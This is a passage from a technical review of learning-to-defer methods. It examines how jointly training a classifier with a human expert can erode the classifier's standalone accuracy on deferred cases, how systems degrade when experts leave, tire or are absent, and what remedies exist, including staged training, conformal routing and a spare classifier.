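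On the four real datasets, three of the joint losses reduced the classifier's overall accuracy little or not at all. Theory predicts this for the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses. It is surprising for the 2023 loss, which can cut the training signal on the expert's cases to a twentieth of its normal strength. The likely explanation is that these classifiers built on earlier training. The CIFAR10H network had already trained for 200 passes on the original CIFAR-10 photographs. The X-ray network had first trained on images with no human answers, and then had only three passes with the expert. The tweets were supplied as features from an already trained language model. The 2023 loss tends to preserve skill that a classifier already has. The results are encouraging for anyone adding deferral to a competent classifier, but they are much weaker evidence about training one from scratch.

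The method of Okati and colleagues lowered standalone accuracy by 3 to 16 points on three of the real datasets. It is also the method that most clearly stops training the classifier on the human's cases. But its rejector worked badly in these runs. The human was 9.7 points more accurate than the classifier over all the tweets, but only 3.4 points more accurate on the tenth that the rejector ranked highest for deferral. On the tweets and on CIFAR10H, no mixture of this classifier and the human beat the human alone. The classifier's loss of accuracy did not help the team, and much of it must be on cases the rejector would have left to the classifier.

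The asymmetric softmax gives the clearest case of a loss hidden by system accuracy. At a target coverage of 70% on the tweets, its system accuracy was 92.2%, and the staged system's was 92.1%. With deferral off, the asymmetric softmax classifier was right on 84.1% of tweets and the staged classifier on 87.5%. The human's lead on the deferred tweets was 28 points in the asymmetric softmax system and 16 in the staged system. If the asymmetric softmax classifier was at least as accurate as the staged one on the tweets it kept, the 3.4-point gap comes entirely from the roughly 30% it deferred, and its lost skill on those tweets was at least 11 points.

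The same loss gave a much stranger result on the X-rays, where the human's accuracy on the deferred images was 88.7 points higher than the classifier's at 80% coverage. The classifier can therefore have been right on at most 11.3% of those images, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. Perhaps nearly all the deferred images had an opacity and the classifier answered "no" to almost every one. A failure this extreme may be due as much to a problem in one short training run as to specialisation, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

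On the synthetic data, three of the joint methods improved standalone accuracy. The labels on the expert's side of that dataset are random, so a classifier has no skill to lose there. A linear model that ignores those cases can fit its boundary better to the rest.

### When the expert's answer is the only record

All these experiments had correct labels for the deferred cases. A hospital may have only the radiologist's opinion on a deferred X-ray, and scoring the classifier against that opinion measures its agreement with the radiologist rather than its accuracy.

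For a yes-or-no question, suppose the radiologist is right with probability E and makes mistakes independently of the classifier's. A classifier with accuracy A then agrees with the radiologist with probability EA + (1 − E)(1 − A). Comparing two classifiers this way gives

$$\text{apparent lost skill}=(2E-1)\,(A^{\circ}_{\text{def}}-A_{\text{def}})$$

With the invented hospital's radiologist, who is right on 95% of deferred images, the 26.25-point loss would be measured as 23.6 points. With an expert who is right 75% of the time, the measured loss would be half the real one. The loss can also be overstated. If the comparison classifier was trained on radiologists' labels and learned their habits, it will agree with them even when they are wrong, and its measured accuracy will be too high.

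Researchers usually avoid the problem by finding a better judge than the expert under test, such as the 30 volunteers per galaxy or the pathologist with unlimited time. A hospital could do the same for a random sample of its deferred X-rays. A small sample is enough for a rough estimate. With 100 independently checked images, the 26-point loss in the example would have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, depending on how often the two classifiers are wrong on the same images.

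The classifier's own answer may also be missing. Palomba and colleagues treat deferral as an intervention, like a drug in a trial. Each case has two potential outcomes, whether the human would be right and whether the model would be right. What anyone can learn about the difference depends on whose answers exist. In both of the following situations, they assume that the right answers are known.

If the model's predictions are available for every case, we can tell whether the human and the model were each right on every deferred case. Subtracting the model's accuracy on those cases from the human's gives the human's lead, E_def − A_def in the notation used earlier. The lead also equals system accuracy minus standalone accuracy, divided by the share of cases deferred, so a company could let an outsider calculate it by disclosing those three numbers without the individual predictions.

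Sometimes nobody can get the model's predictions on deferred cases, because running the model may be expensive or its owner may refuse to release answers that the system never used. For these situations, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study in educational psychology. The rejector scores each case and defers those above a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be similar, except that the human answered those above it and the model answered those below. If the human and the model would each be about as accurate just above the threshold as just below it, the jump in accuracy at the threshold is how much more accurate the human is than the model there. That assumption could fail if, for example, people try harder on cases they know the model has passed to them.

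The threshold is close to the worst place to measure lost skill. A well-tuned rejector puts it where the human and the classifier are about equally good, so the human's lead there is near zero. The classifier could do very badly on cases far above the threshold without affecting the estimate. In the asymmetric softmax system at 70% coverage on the tweets, the human led the classifier by an average of 28 points across all deferred tweets. The estimated lead at the threshold was −11 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

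Even a full set of predictions gives only the human's lead over the joint classifier. Finding how much of that lead is lost skill also requires the comparison classifier's answers on the same deferred cases. The lost skill is the human's lead over the joint classifier minus the human's lead over the comparison classifier.

Palomba and colleagues also discuss a 2023 method by Choe and colleagues that estimates how accurate a classifier would have been if it could not decline to answer, even when its answers on the declined cases are missing. But the method requires that the classifier decline cases partly at random, and Palomba and colleagues object that nobody should send patients to a doctor at random. A hospital that runs its own classifier can more simply have it answer every deferred X-ray, store the answer without showing it to the radiologist, and compare it later with an independent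 diagnosis.

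## What happens when the expert leaves, is replaced or cannot be reached?

Suppose the radiologist in the invented hospital retires. The successor is right on 70% of the X-rays the rejector sends over, compared with 95% for the old radiologist. If nobody retrains either system, the jointly trained one falls from 95% to 85% accuracy, and the one with the separately trained classifier falls from 93.5% to 83.5%. Both lose ten points, so the hospital can't tell from the drop alone what has gone wrong.

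The two systems differ once the hospital fits a new rejector to the successor. The separately trained classifier is right on 86.25% of the deferred X-rays, above the successor's 70%, so the new rejector gives those X-rays to the classifier and accuracy recovers to 90%. In the other system, the classifier would be right on only 60% of them, below the successor's 70%, so the new rejector makes the same decisions as the old one and accuracy stays at 85%.

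| Situation | Trained jointly | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Old radiologist | 95% | 93.5% |
| Successor, old rejector | 85% | 83.5% |
| Successor, new rejector | 85% | 90% |
| No radiologist, classifier answers everything | 81% | 90% |

Stale routing is easier to repair than lost skill. A new rejector can be trained on a sample of the successor's answers to X-rays with known diagnoses, and the classifier can stay as it is. To repair lost skill, the hospital has to retrain the classifier on the kinds of X-ray that were left to the original expert, and accept 85% accuracy until that is done.

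### Dividing up the damage

Let e be the successor's accuracy on the cases the old rejector defers. As before, E_def is the old expert's accuracy on those cases, A_def is the classifier's, and A°_def is that of a comparable classifier trained without the expert. The drop in accuracy on the deferred cases then has three parts:

$$E_{\text{def}}-e=\underbrace{\max(e,A_{\text{def}})-e}_{\text{stale routing}}+\underbrace{\max(e,A^{\circ}_{\text{def}})-\max(e,A_{\text{def}})}_{\text{lost skill}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{def}}-\max(e,A^{\circ}_{\text{def}})}_{\text{old expert's own lead}}$$

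A new rejector can recover the first part. Training the classifier alone would have avoided the second. Neither measure can restore the third, which is accuracy that only the old expert could supply. Multiplying each part by 1 − c, the share of cases deferred, gives its effect on the whole system's accuracy. If nobody replaces the expert and the rejector keeps deferring, the deferred cases go unanswered and e is zero.

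| System and change | Stale routing | Lost skill | Old expert's own lead | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, successor | 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Separate, successor | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Joint, nobody | 24 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 38 |
| Separate, nobody | 34.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 38 |

With the successor in place, the same 6.5-point loss counts as lost skill in one system and as stale routing in the other. The successor also hides some of the lost skill, because the jointly trained classifier is right on 60% of the deferred X-rays, 26.25 points below what it could have reached, and the successor makes up 10 of those points by being right on 70%. The full loss shows only when no radiologist is left, or when the remaining one does no better than the classifier.

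The jointly trained system can still be the better choice if the hospital expects to hire an accurate successor. Its classifier contributes 57 percentage points of system accuracy on the X-rays it keeps, and the successor adds 0.4 points for each percentage point of accuracy on the rest. The total exceeds the other system's 90% only if the successor is right on more than 82.5% of the deferred X-rays.

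All these figures treat the deferred X-rays as one block, so they may understate the benefit of re-routing. Suppose the successor is right 80% of the time and the jointly trained classifier 50% on half of these X-rays, and 60% and 70% on the other half. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but a rejector that can tell the halves apart would send the second half to the classifier and raise system accuracy from 85% to 87%. An exact split requires applying the formula to the probabilities of being right on each case and then averaging the results. The successor may also beat the classifier on some cases the old rejector kept, and a new rejector could defer those.

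The tweet experiment by Palomba and colleagues gives a real example of the case in the last row of the first table. The two systems started with almost the same accuracy, but when deferral was switched off, accuracy fell by 8.1 points in the asymmetric softmax system and 4.6 in the staged system. The 3.5-point difference, nearly half of the larger fall, therefore came from the asymmetric system's weaker classifier.

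### Absences and queues

Most experts don't vanish. They take holidays, or more cases arrive than they can read. Let u be the share of deferred cases that the expert can't take, and suppose the classifier answers those instead. System accuracy becomes

$$c\,A_{\text{kept}}+(1-c)\big[(1-u)\,E_{\text{def}}+u\,A_{\text{def}}\big]$$

In the hospital, accuracy over the whole period is 95 − 14u for the jointly trained system and 93.5 − 3.5u for the other one, where u is the share of deferred X-rays that the radiologist does not read. The two are equal at u = 1/7. If the radiologist does not read more than one deferred X-ray in seven, the jointly trained system is less accurate, even if the radiologist still reads most of them.

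A radiologist who works four days out of five is past that point, although the two systems' average accuracies are close, at 92.2% and 92.8%. The gap is much wider for patients who come in on the radiologist's day off, when the jointly trained system is right on 81% of X-rays and the other on 90%.

When the expert is overloaded, the system's accuracy depends heavily on which cases return to the classifier. Suppose the radiologist can read only 300 of the 400 deferred X-rays. If the jointly trained classifier gets 100 of them at random, the system makes about 35 more mistakes and accuracy falls to 91.5%. A good rejector would return the X-rays on which the radiologist's lead over the classifier is smallest. If that lead averages 10 points, the system makes only 10 more mistakes and accuracy is 94%. A queue that returns whichever X-rays have waited too long doesn't select them this way, and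 could even return the hardest ones if those take longest to read.

In a case like Leitão and colleagues' fraud review, where people see only about 5% of purchases, a firm that gradually loses reviewers may not notice any one moment when its system changed, because each step in u lowers accuracy only slightly.

### An expert who tires

An expert can also stay in the job and get worse at it. In a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also searched the CIFAR10H labels and found 18 of 2,571 crowd workers whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks.

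Their remedy makes the rejector depend on time. One version has a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the latest known result of a deferred case, right or wrong. The classifier stays fixed because the researchers assume that the task doesn't change.

The test used CIFAR-10 and simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers. The "ordinary" system in the table uses the same loss but receives no information about time. The last column gives the recurrent version's gain while the expert was 15 points less accurate than usual for five images in a row, a dip that never occurred in training.

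| Crowd worker | Ordinary system | Recurrent version | Gain | Gain during the dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then collapses | 90.38% | 93.70% | 3.32 | 2.43 |
| Lapses briefly, then recovers | 91.51% | 93.66% | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| Declines mildly late on | 93.93% | 94.84% | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Replaying the workers' actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers per worker, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

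Most of the gain comes from knowing the worker's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback on whether answers were right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. But a rejector that relies on the usual pattern keeps deferring at hours when the worker is normally good, even if the work is bad. Feedback therefore helped more during the dip, raising the gain by as much as 0.58 points, and the gains returned to normal once the dip ended.

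The results are more mixed when the session runs past its trained length of 50 images. For ten more images, the simulated expert's accuracy stayed at its final level, shifted up or down by as much as 10 points. With the worker who collapses, the recurrent version led the ordinary system by 5.7 to 8.2 points. With the worker who declines mildly, it was 1.6 points behind when the worker got 10 points worse. The simpler version, which reused its last deferral output, stayed ahead in every test.

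These experiments are about stale routing. They compare rejectors with one another and not with a system whose classifier trained alone, so they can't measure how much skill the classifier lost. The set-up also does little to cause such a loss. The simulated expert's chance of being right depends on the time and not on the image, so the expert doesn't reliably handle any particular kind of image on which the classifier could do badly without harming the system. The training loss is Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 cross-entropy loss at full weight, which still trains the classifier on cases the expert gets right. In a test on chest X-rays, the network was also trained without deferral first.

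The X-ray test also makes it uncertain how much ordinary tiredness matters. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of drift over a working week from a study of residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracies of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged between 50% and 100%, which they describe as a stress test. With the amplified drift, the average AUROC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 to 0.836 (AUROC measures how well scores separate positive from negative cases, and 0.5 is chance). A hospital whose radiologists are only normally tired might see no benefit.

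Even a time-aware rejector learns whether the expert is right only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring after the expert has a bad spell, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

### Experts who come and go

The same kind of check also works in the other direction, by letting the classifier try cases that the system would normally defer. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, built a system that does both. It learns from each case while in use, and the available experts can differ from case to case. It receives feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right. If it defers, it gets no information about what its own classifier should have answered.

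To avoid getting stuck, the system sometimes picks an action at random from all the labels and available experts. In a test on news articles with four topics and three experts, the chance of a random pick started at one half and fell to about 3% by the 100,000th article. By then, with seven possible actions, the system randomly tries the correct label on about one in 220 of the articles it would otherwise defer. The method compensates by giving each of those tries about 220 times the usual weight. On average, the classifier still gets its full training signal on deferred cases, but through rare, large updates.

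This is the only method in this group designed to keep running the classifier on the expert's cases. Expert absences also help, because the system is more likely to classify a case itself when every expert who knows the topic is away. However, some real cases get random answers, which is tolerable for sorting news but hard to justify in a hospital.

In the hardest version of the news test, each simulated expert at first classified two topics perfectly and guessed on the others, then gradually switched to a different pair. The experts' availability started at 70% and then drifted. Dang and colleagues report that the system kept finding suitable experts and that its accuracy rose. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of cases grows eightfold. Because that strategy may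 use the experts whenever they are available, the guarantee covers the classifier and experts together, and a classifier that is useless alone could satisfy it.

Another of their tests suggests that this worry also applies in practice. They used CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added. The experts were built from human labels, stayed the same throughout, and were right on 43 to 45% of images overall. The learned policy sent about 95% of the images to the experts and was right on 65.2%. A simple rule that let the classifier label an image if it was at least 50% confident, and otherwise picked an expert at random, was right on 61.5%.

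The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each system's own answers were right. Under the simple rule, the classifier kept about 45% of images and was right on roughly 88% of them. Under the learned policy, it answered about 5% of images and was right on roughly 14%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The 14% is rough because the published figures are averages over five runs. Most of those answers may have been the random tries, which would reveal little about what the classifier had learned. Either way, these results don't show how accurate the classifier would be without the three experts. Combining the rule's classifier with the policy's choice of experts would probably have beaten both systems.

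### Experts the system has never met

A hospital that changes radiologists every shift can't train a new system each time. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that existing methods would require this, because a system customised to one person "will break" when that person's behaviour changes. To avoid retraining, their rejector takes a second input, a small set of cases with known answers that the new expert has also judged. A radiologist could produce this set by diagnosing some old X-rays before the shift starts.

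One experiment used ten simulated experts for training and replaced five of them with new ones for the test. On CIFAR-10, each expert was always right on one class; on the other classes it answered correctly with a fixed probability and otherwise guessed. The rejector saw 50 of the expert's answers. The new method beat a rejector fitted to the average expert, most clearly when the experts differed most, but helped little when they were nearly identical.

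Tailor and colleagues also tried giving the rejector no information about the expert. It then kept nearly 99% of cases for the classifier, which they call a safe decision. That is safe only if the classifier is accurate enough on its own, and in the invented hospital this would be true of only one of the two systems. If an unknown radiologist were right on 70% of the deferred X-rays, the separately trained system would score 90% by keeping every case and 83.5% by deferring as before, but the jointly trained system would score 81% by keeping every case and 85% by deferring as before.

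The CIFAR-10 classifier could probably work without its expert, because the network started from ordinary training without one and the loss kept the classifier's full training signal. Training for many experts may also offer some protection. If each expert is good at something different, giving up any one class helps with only a few of them. This protection disappears if the whole profession is good at the same cases. A classifier that neglected cases all radiologists handle well could be paired with a new radiologist without harm, and the weakness would show only when no radiologist was on duty.

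The experiments don't separate these possibilities. Tailor and colleagues plot classifier accuracy in their supplement, and they found that most of the gain in system accuracy from one variant of their method came from a better classifier. But comparing variants of deferral training can't show what the classifier would have learned without an expert.

A weakness of the method lies in how it represents people. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, found that it struggled with experts whose strengths lay outside anything in training. They replaced the learned summary of an expert with a simple estimate for each class. An expert who has judged n cases of a class and got t right receives an estimated accuracy of

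$$\frac{t+1}{n+2}$$

along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Five right out of five gives 86%, and one out of five gives 29%. With 50 cases spread over ten classes, there are only about five per class, so the uncertainty is considerable. On four medical imaging datasets, Strong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 28% with unseen experts.

The same team's *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to each class having a fixed place in the rejector's input. If no expert in training was good at, say, the seventh class, the rejector may never learn what a high number in the seventh place means. The new rejector gets the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class and the expert's estimated skill at that class, but not which class it is, so what it learns about one class carries over to all of them. In tests that included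 ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with answers from real people, the new rejector dealt better with unseen experts, including some unlike those in training.

The change concerns the rejector, so these tests again measure routing. But the design makes good routing depend on the classifier in a new way. If a skin lesion is a melanoma and the classifier's first choice is a harmless mole, the rejector looks up how good the doctor is at recognising moles. A classifier that has lost its skill on the doctor's cases will often rank the wrong class first, so the rejector will often use the estimate for the wrong class. Lost skill could therefore make stale routing harder to repair. The formula above leaves out this effect because it assumes that the new rejector always picks the better of the classifier and the expert.

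A hospital can avoid this problem if its classifier never depended on a particular expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses such a classifier and trains no rejector. It relies on conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, and a larger set when the classifier is less certain. Ambiguous cases go to the expert who seems best suited to them, based on a small set of assessed answers. In tests with several experts, this method matched or beat trained rejectors when data were scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. Adding an expert means assessing that person's answers, and losing one doesn't change the classifier. The method still needs a new assessment when an expert's accuracy drifts, a case the paper leaves to future work.

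## Which training methods keep the classifier able to work alone, and at what price?

Staged training prevents a classifier from losing skill to the expert if engineers freeze the classifier's parameters before they fit the rejector. The expert then has no influence on the classifier's training, so the classifier in service is the same as the comparison classifier and its lost skill is zero by definition. It may still do badly on deferred cases because they are hard or because it had too little data.

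According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the best rejector for a frozen classifier defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. However, a different classifier might have worked better with the expert.

### How much can freezing cost?

Charusaie and colleagues bound how much better the other team could be. They measure a class of models by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. A single threshold with + above and − below has a VC dimension of 1, because it can't give + to the lower of two inputs and − to the higher.

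Let d_H be the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_R that of the rejectors. Every pair of classes has some task and expert for which staged training falls furthest behind joint training. Charusaie and colleagues take the pair of classes for which this worst gap is smallest, among all pairs with those dimensions, and prove that the gap Δ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}$$

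The lower bound applies to every class of classifiers and comes from the construction described earlier, with almost equally common inputs. For a single threshold, two inputs are enough and the bound is one half. If the lower input is + and the higher is −, and the expert is right only on the lower one, which is slightly more common, then the staged system is right about 50% of the time and the joint system is always right. Freezing the classifier therefore lowers the team's accuracy by about 50 points, while its standalone accuracy is barely higher than that of the jointly trained classifier.

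The upper bound comes from a special class in which a classifier can answer "positive" on at most d_H inputs and a rejector can defer at most d_R. Deferring d_R inputs to the expert frees at most d_R of the classifier's positive answers for other inputs. The d_R least valuable of its d_H positive answers affect at most a fraction d_R/d_H of all cases, so joint training can gain at most that much. With 1,000 positive answers and 10 deferrals, the limit is one percentage point.

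An engineer can't rely on that limit for an ordinary network, because the proof covers only the most favourable class of each size. The limit is also uninformative when the rejector is as complex as the classifier, since d_R/d_H is then at least 1. The lower bound is more useful, and it shrinks as classifiers grow but never reaches zero.

Charusaie and colleagues tested the trend on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, with from 1 to 100 channels in each of the two convolutional layers, and repeated each run ten times. Joint training's advantage shrank as the classifier grew. The rejector had the largest network throughout, so the upper bound can't explain the result.

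Joint training used the 2020 cross-entropy loss, with its weight α chosen on a validation set from 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Low values of α put standalone accuracy at risk. The comparison therefore measures how much staged training reduces the team's performance, but not how much of the classifier's standalone skill it preserves.

In larger networks, staged training usually gives only slightly lower system accuracy than joint training. Mozannar and Sontag found that their joint method beat staged training by an average of 1.01 points on CIFAR-10, by 1.60 points on CIFAR-100 when the expert knew between 30 and 90 classes, and by 1.2 points on CIFAR10H. On tweets, with one of their simulated experts, the joint method reached 92.91% and staged training 92.42%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

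Even these figures probably overstate how much a system loses by keeping the classifier able to work alone. Most of them come from the loss at α = 1, which still trains the classifier at full strength on the expert's cases. Part of its lead over staged systems may therefore come from better routing or from learning both tasks in one network, and a staged system with a better rejector could close some of the gap.

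When expert answers are scarce, freezing the classifier may have no downside. In the error guarantees of Charusaie and colleagues, the term for fitting the classifier is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases. If the expert has answered one case in ten, that term is about a third as large for staged training as for joint training, because staged training can also fit the classifier to the cases the expert hasn't answered.

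### Routing around a fixed model

Two methods from the previous sections build the whole system around a classifier that never learns about the experts, as the training procedure in each paper confirms.

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, the conformal step uses the scores of the right labels on 1,000 labeled images to set a cutoff that the right label passes in a chosen share of cases. If only one label passes for a new image, the classifier answers. If several do, the system scores each expert on those labels and picks the expert with the highest score.

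Suppose the labels left are melanoma and harmless mole. The method looks up the doctor's answers to earlier images of these two kinds, keeps those where the doctor named one of the two, and calculates the share that were right. If a doctor judged 40 such images, named one of the two labels on 36 and was right on 30, the score is 30/36, or 83%. The doctor was right on 75% of all 40, so the score can overstate the accuracy of a doctor who often names a third condition.

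The test on skin lesions used nine simulated experts and three kinds of network. The table compares the conformal method with the deferral training of Verma and colleagues (2023). Both methods started from the same trained networks.

| Network | Classifier alone | Conformal system | Verma system | Sent to experts, conformal | Sent to experts, Verma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.15% | 89.58% | 89.15% | 39% | 15% |
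| VGG-11 | 81.69% | 90.02% | 90.16% | 37% | 12% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.85% | 90.82% | 90.21% | 32% | 7% |

The conformal system loses almost no accuracy, but it uses two and a half to four and a half times as much of the experts' time. If all the experts left, its accuracy would fall by 7 to 8.4 points, though none of that drop would come from the classifier having lost skill. On CIFAR10H, however, the Verma system used more of the experts' time. It sent nearly all images to people, compared with 49 to 64% for the conformal system, and was a fraction of a point more accurate.

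The conformal method scores experts by class, so it assumes that a doctor is equally good at all melanomas. Unlike a trained rejector, it could not learn that the doctor struggles with one kind.

In DeCCaF, the fraud-review system of Alves and colleagues, a second model takes a case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates the chance that this analyst would be right. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once:

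$$\max_{A}\ \sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a}$$

Here A_{i,a} is 1 if case i gets decision a and 0 otherwise. A decision is either one of the classifier's two possible answers or a referral to a particular analyst. Each case gets exactly one decision, and no analyst gets more cases than they have time for.

Assigning cases across the whole batch matters when the analyst's time is short. Suppose an analyst can review only one of two cases. The analyst's probability of being right is 0.95 on the first and 0.90 on the second, and the classifier's is 0.90 and 0.60. Giving the analyst the first case, which they are more likely to get right, produces 1.55 correct decisions on average, while giving them the second produces 1.80. If the analyst is absent, their capacity can be set to zero for the next batch without retraining anything.

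The tests used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and teams of nine simulated analysts. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the flagged ones among the analysts and the classifier. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting each missed fraud as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | DeCCaF | One-vs-all | Classifier alone | Reject everything flagged |
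|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.057 | 3.40 | 3.63 | 4.58 | 4.79 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.19 | 3.55 | 4.01 | 5.27 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

Alves and colleagues gave the one-vs-all system the same classifier as DeCCaF, so DeCCaF's lead comes from modelling and assigning the analysts better. They did not include a jointly trained classifier in the comparison, so how much performance is lost by training separately remains unknown for this task. They varied the analysts' capacities around an equal split but did not test what happens when many analysts are absent at once.

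The "classifier alone" column shows that, without analysts, costs would rise by 35% in the first row. In the last row, the classifier would do slightly worse than a rule that rejects every flagged application. Separate training preserves a classifier's skill, but that skill may not be enough to run the service.

### Ordinary training first, deferral last

A compromise is to train the classifier normally, then briefly train it to work with the expert. For their chest X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it on the X-rays for three passes with ordinary cross-entropy, then one pass with their deferral loss. They chose α separately for each of five findings. The staged systems were trained for four passes with cross-entropy.

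When the simulated radiologist was always right on images showing a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time on the others, the joint system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the staged system's, depending on the finding.

Mozannar and Sontag did not score the classifier separately on the X-rays it deferred, so they did not directly test whether it kept its skill there. Their plot of system AUROC against coverage gives indirect evidence. It runs up to 100% coverage, where the classifier answers everything, and they report that their method's curve was above the staged systems' over the whole range. If that includes the last point, one pass of deferral training did not weaken the classifier over all images, though a gain on the other X-rays could hide a loss on the deferred ones.

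In a second experiment, on CIFAR10H, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on 50,000 images without human answers, then fine-tuned it for deferral on 5,000 images that had them. Its system accuracy was 96.03%, compared with 96.29% for a version trained for deferral on all the images, with the missing human answers estimated, and 95.09% for the staged system. The fine-tuned system was thus 0.26 percentage points less accurate than the version trained for deferral on all the images, but it kept most of that version's gain over the staged system.

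Charusaie and colleagues trained the classifier first on all the images and then for deferral on those with expert answers. This beat joint training from scratch but still trailed staged training when the expert had answered very few images.

The skin lesion study is the only one of these to report a change in standalone accuracy. After fifty further passes of deferral training, accuracy was 3.76 to 4.93% higher than that of the classifier in the conformal system. But the conformal system's classifier had only half as much training in total, and fifty more ordinary passes might have helped it as much or more. Both loss functions that Verma and colleagues derived for several experts also keep the ordinary training signal at full strength. The result rules out a large overall drop in accuracy in this case, consistent with the small drops that Palomba and colleagues found in networks with earlier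 training.

No experiment has settled how long the final training stage can safely last. When the loss hardly trains the classifier on deferred cases, each further pass may shift more of the network's capacity from those cases to others. An engineer can score the classifier on all validation cases after each pass and stop when accuracy on the deferred ones begins to fall.

### Practice without the expert

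Engineers can keep training the classifier on every case instead of relying on what it learned earlier. One way is to add the classification term that Mozannar and colleagues offer with their 2023 loss. They report that deferred cases then still provide a training signal, which helps complex models learn from limited data. The term may therefore also improve the combined performance of the classifier and expert when data are limited.

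When capacity is short, it has a price. Take the four-point example again, and let the training objective count the team's mistakes with weight 1 − u and the classifier's own mistakes with weight u. A threshold of 1.5 leaves the team with 5 mistakes and the classifier with 10. A threshold of 3.5 leaves the team with none and the classifier with 40. The two are equally good when

$$5(1-u)+10u=40u$$

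which gives u = 1/7. With any larger weight, training keeps the classifier at 90% standalone accuracy and gives up 5 points of team accuracy. With any smaller weight, the added loss protects nothing in this example.

The weight u can be read as the share of cases in which the expert is absent. Removing the expert at random from that share of training cases, and making the classifier answer them itself, gives the same objective on average as the blended loss. A hospital whose radiologist is away one day in five could therefore set u to 0.2, and training would aim for the best average accuracy over the whole week. If p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and the radiologist is right, the pull on the classifier under the blended loss would be about a quarter of its ordinary strength, instead of a twentieth.

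The match holds only if the expert's absences are unrelated to the cases. If the radiologist is away at night and night patients are sicker, random absences in training will give the classifier too little practice on the sicker patients it must classify alone.

Simulated absence is still a proposal, since there seems to be no published test of whether it preserves standalone accuracy. The closest existing method, from Dang and colleagues, uses a training loss that ignores any expert who is unavailable at that moment. If three experts are each available 70% of the time and their absences are independent, all three are away less than 3% of the time, so the classifier would get little practice working alone.

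The added loss has better support, at least at full strength. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with the decoupled loss of Montreuil and colleagues nearly matched one trained without experts, but the experts had no speciality that would have given the classifier a reason to specialise. A convincing test would use a small network and an expert with a clear speciality, and measure the classifier's accuracy on deferred cases for several values of u.

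### A spare classifier

A hospital can also keep two classifiers. One trains jointly with the radiologist and works with the radiologist. The other trains alone and takes over the deferred cases when the radiologist is away. This too is a proposal without a published test, but its main benefit follows from simple arithmetic. Here it is for the invented hospital, with the best available routing in each case:

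| | Radiologist present | One deferred X-ray in five unread | Successor who is right on 70% | No radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint classifier only | 95% | 92.2% | 85% | 81% |
| Staged system | 93.5% | 92.8% | 90% | 90% |
| Joint classifier and spare | 95% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The pair does at least as well as either alternative in every column. Without a radiologist, it beats the classifier trained alone, because the rejector still sends the 600 kept X-rays to the joint classifier, which is better at them. The spare handles the other 400 exactly as well as a classifier that had never trained with an expert, so the fallback no longer suffers from the lost skill. The pair still can't recover the 3.5 points that only the old radiologist could add.

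The spare classifier can also give the radiologist a sound second opinion on each deferred X-ray, which addresses the complaint about advice that came up in fraud review.

The extra training takes little time for networks of this size. In the skin lesion study, a full run of deferral training took about 10 to 22 minutes. Keeping a spare classifier roughly doubles storage and memory use, although the hospital can load the spare only when it needs it.

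Keeping a spare classifier adds upkeep. The hospital has to test the spare on deferred cases with independently checked diagnoses, and also test the switch from the radiologist to the spare. Both classifiers need retraining when the scanners or the patients change. Because the spare is normally idle, it is easy to forget, so the hospital should run it regularly on recent deferred X-rays and record the results.

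Two-step training produces a classifier that can work alone after the first step. In the chest X-ray experiment, the network had reached this point after three ordinary passes, before it was trained on any of the expert's answers. Saving a copy then would require only storage, though the copy might be slightly less accurate than a classifier trained for the full four passes.

### The case for letting the skill go

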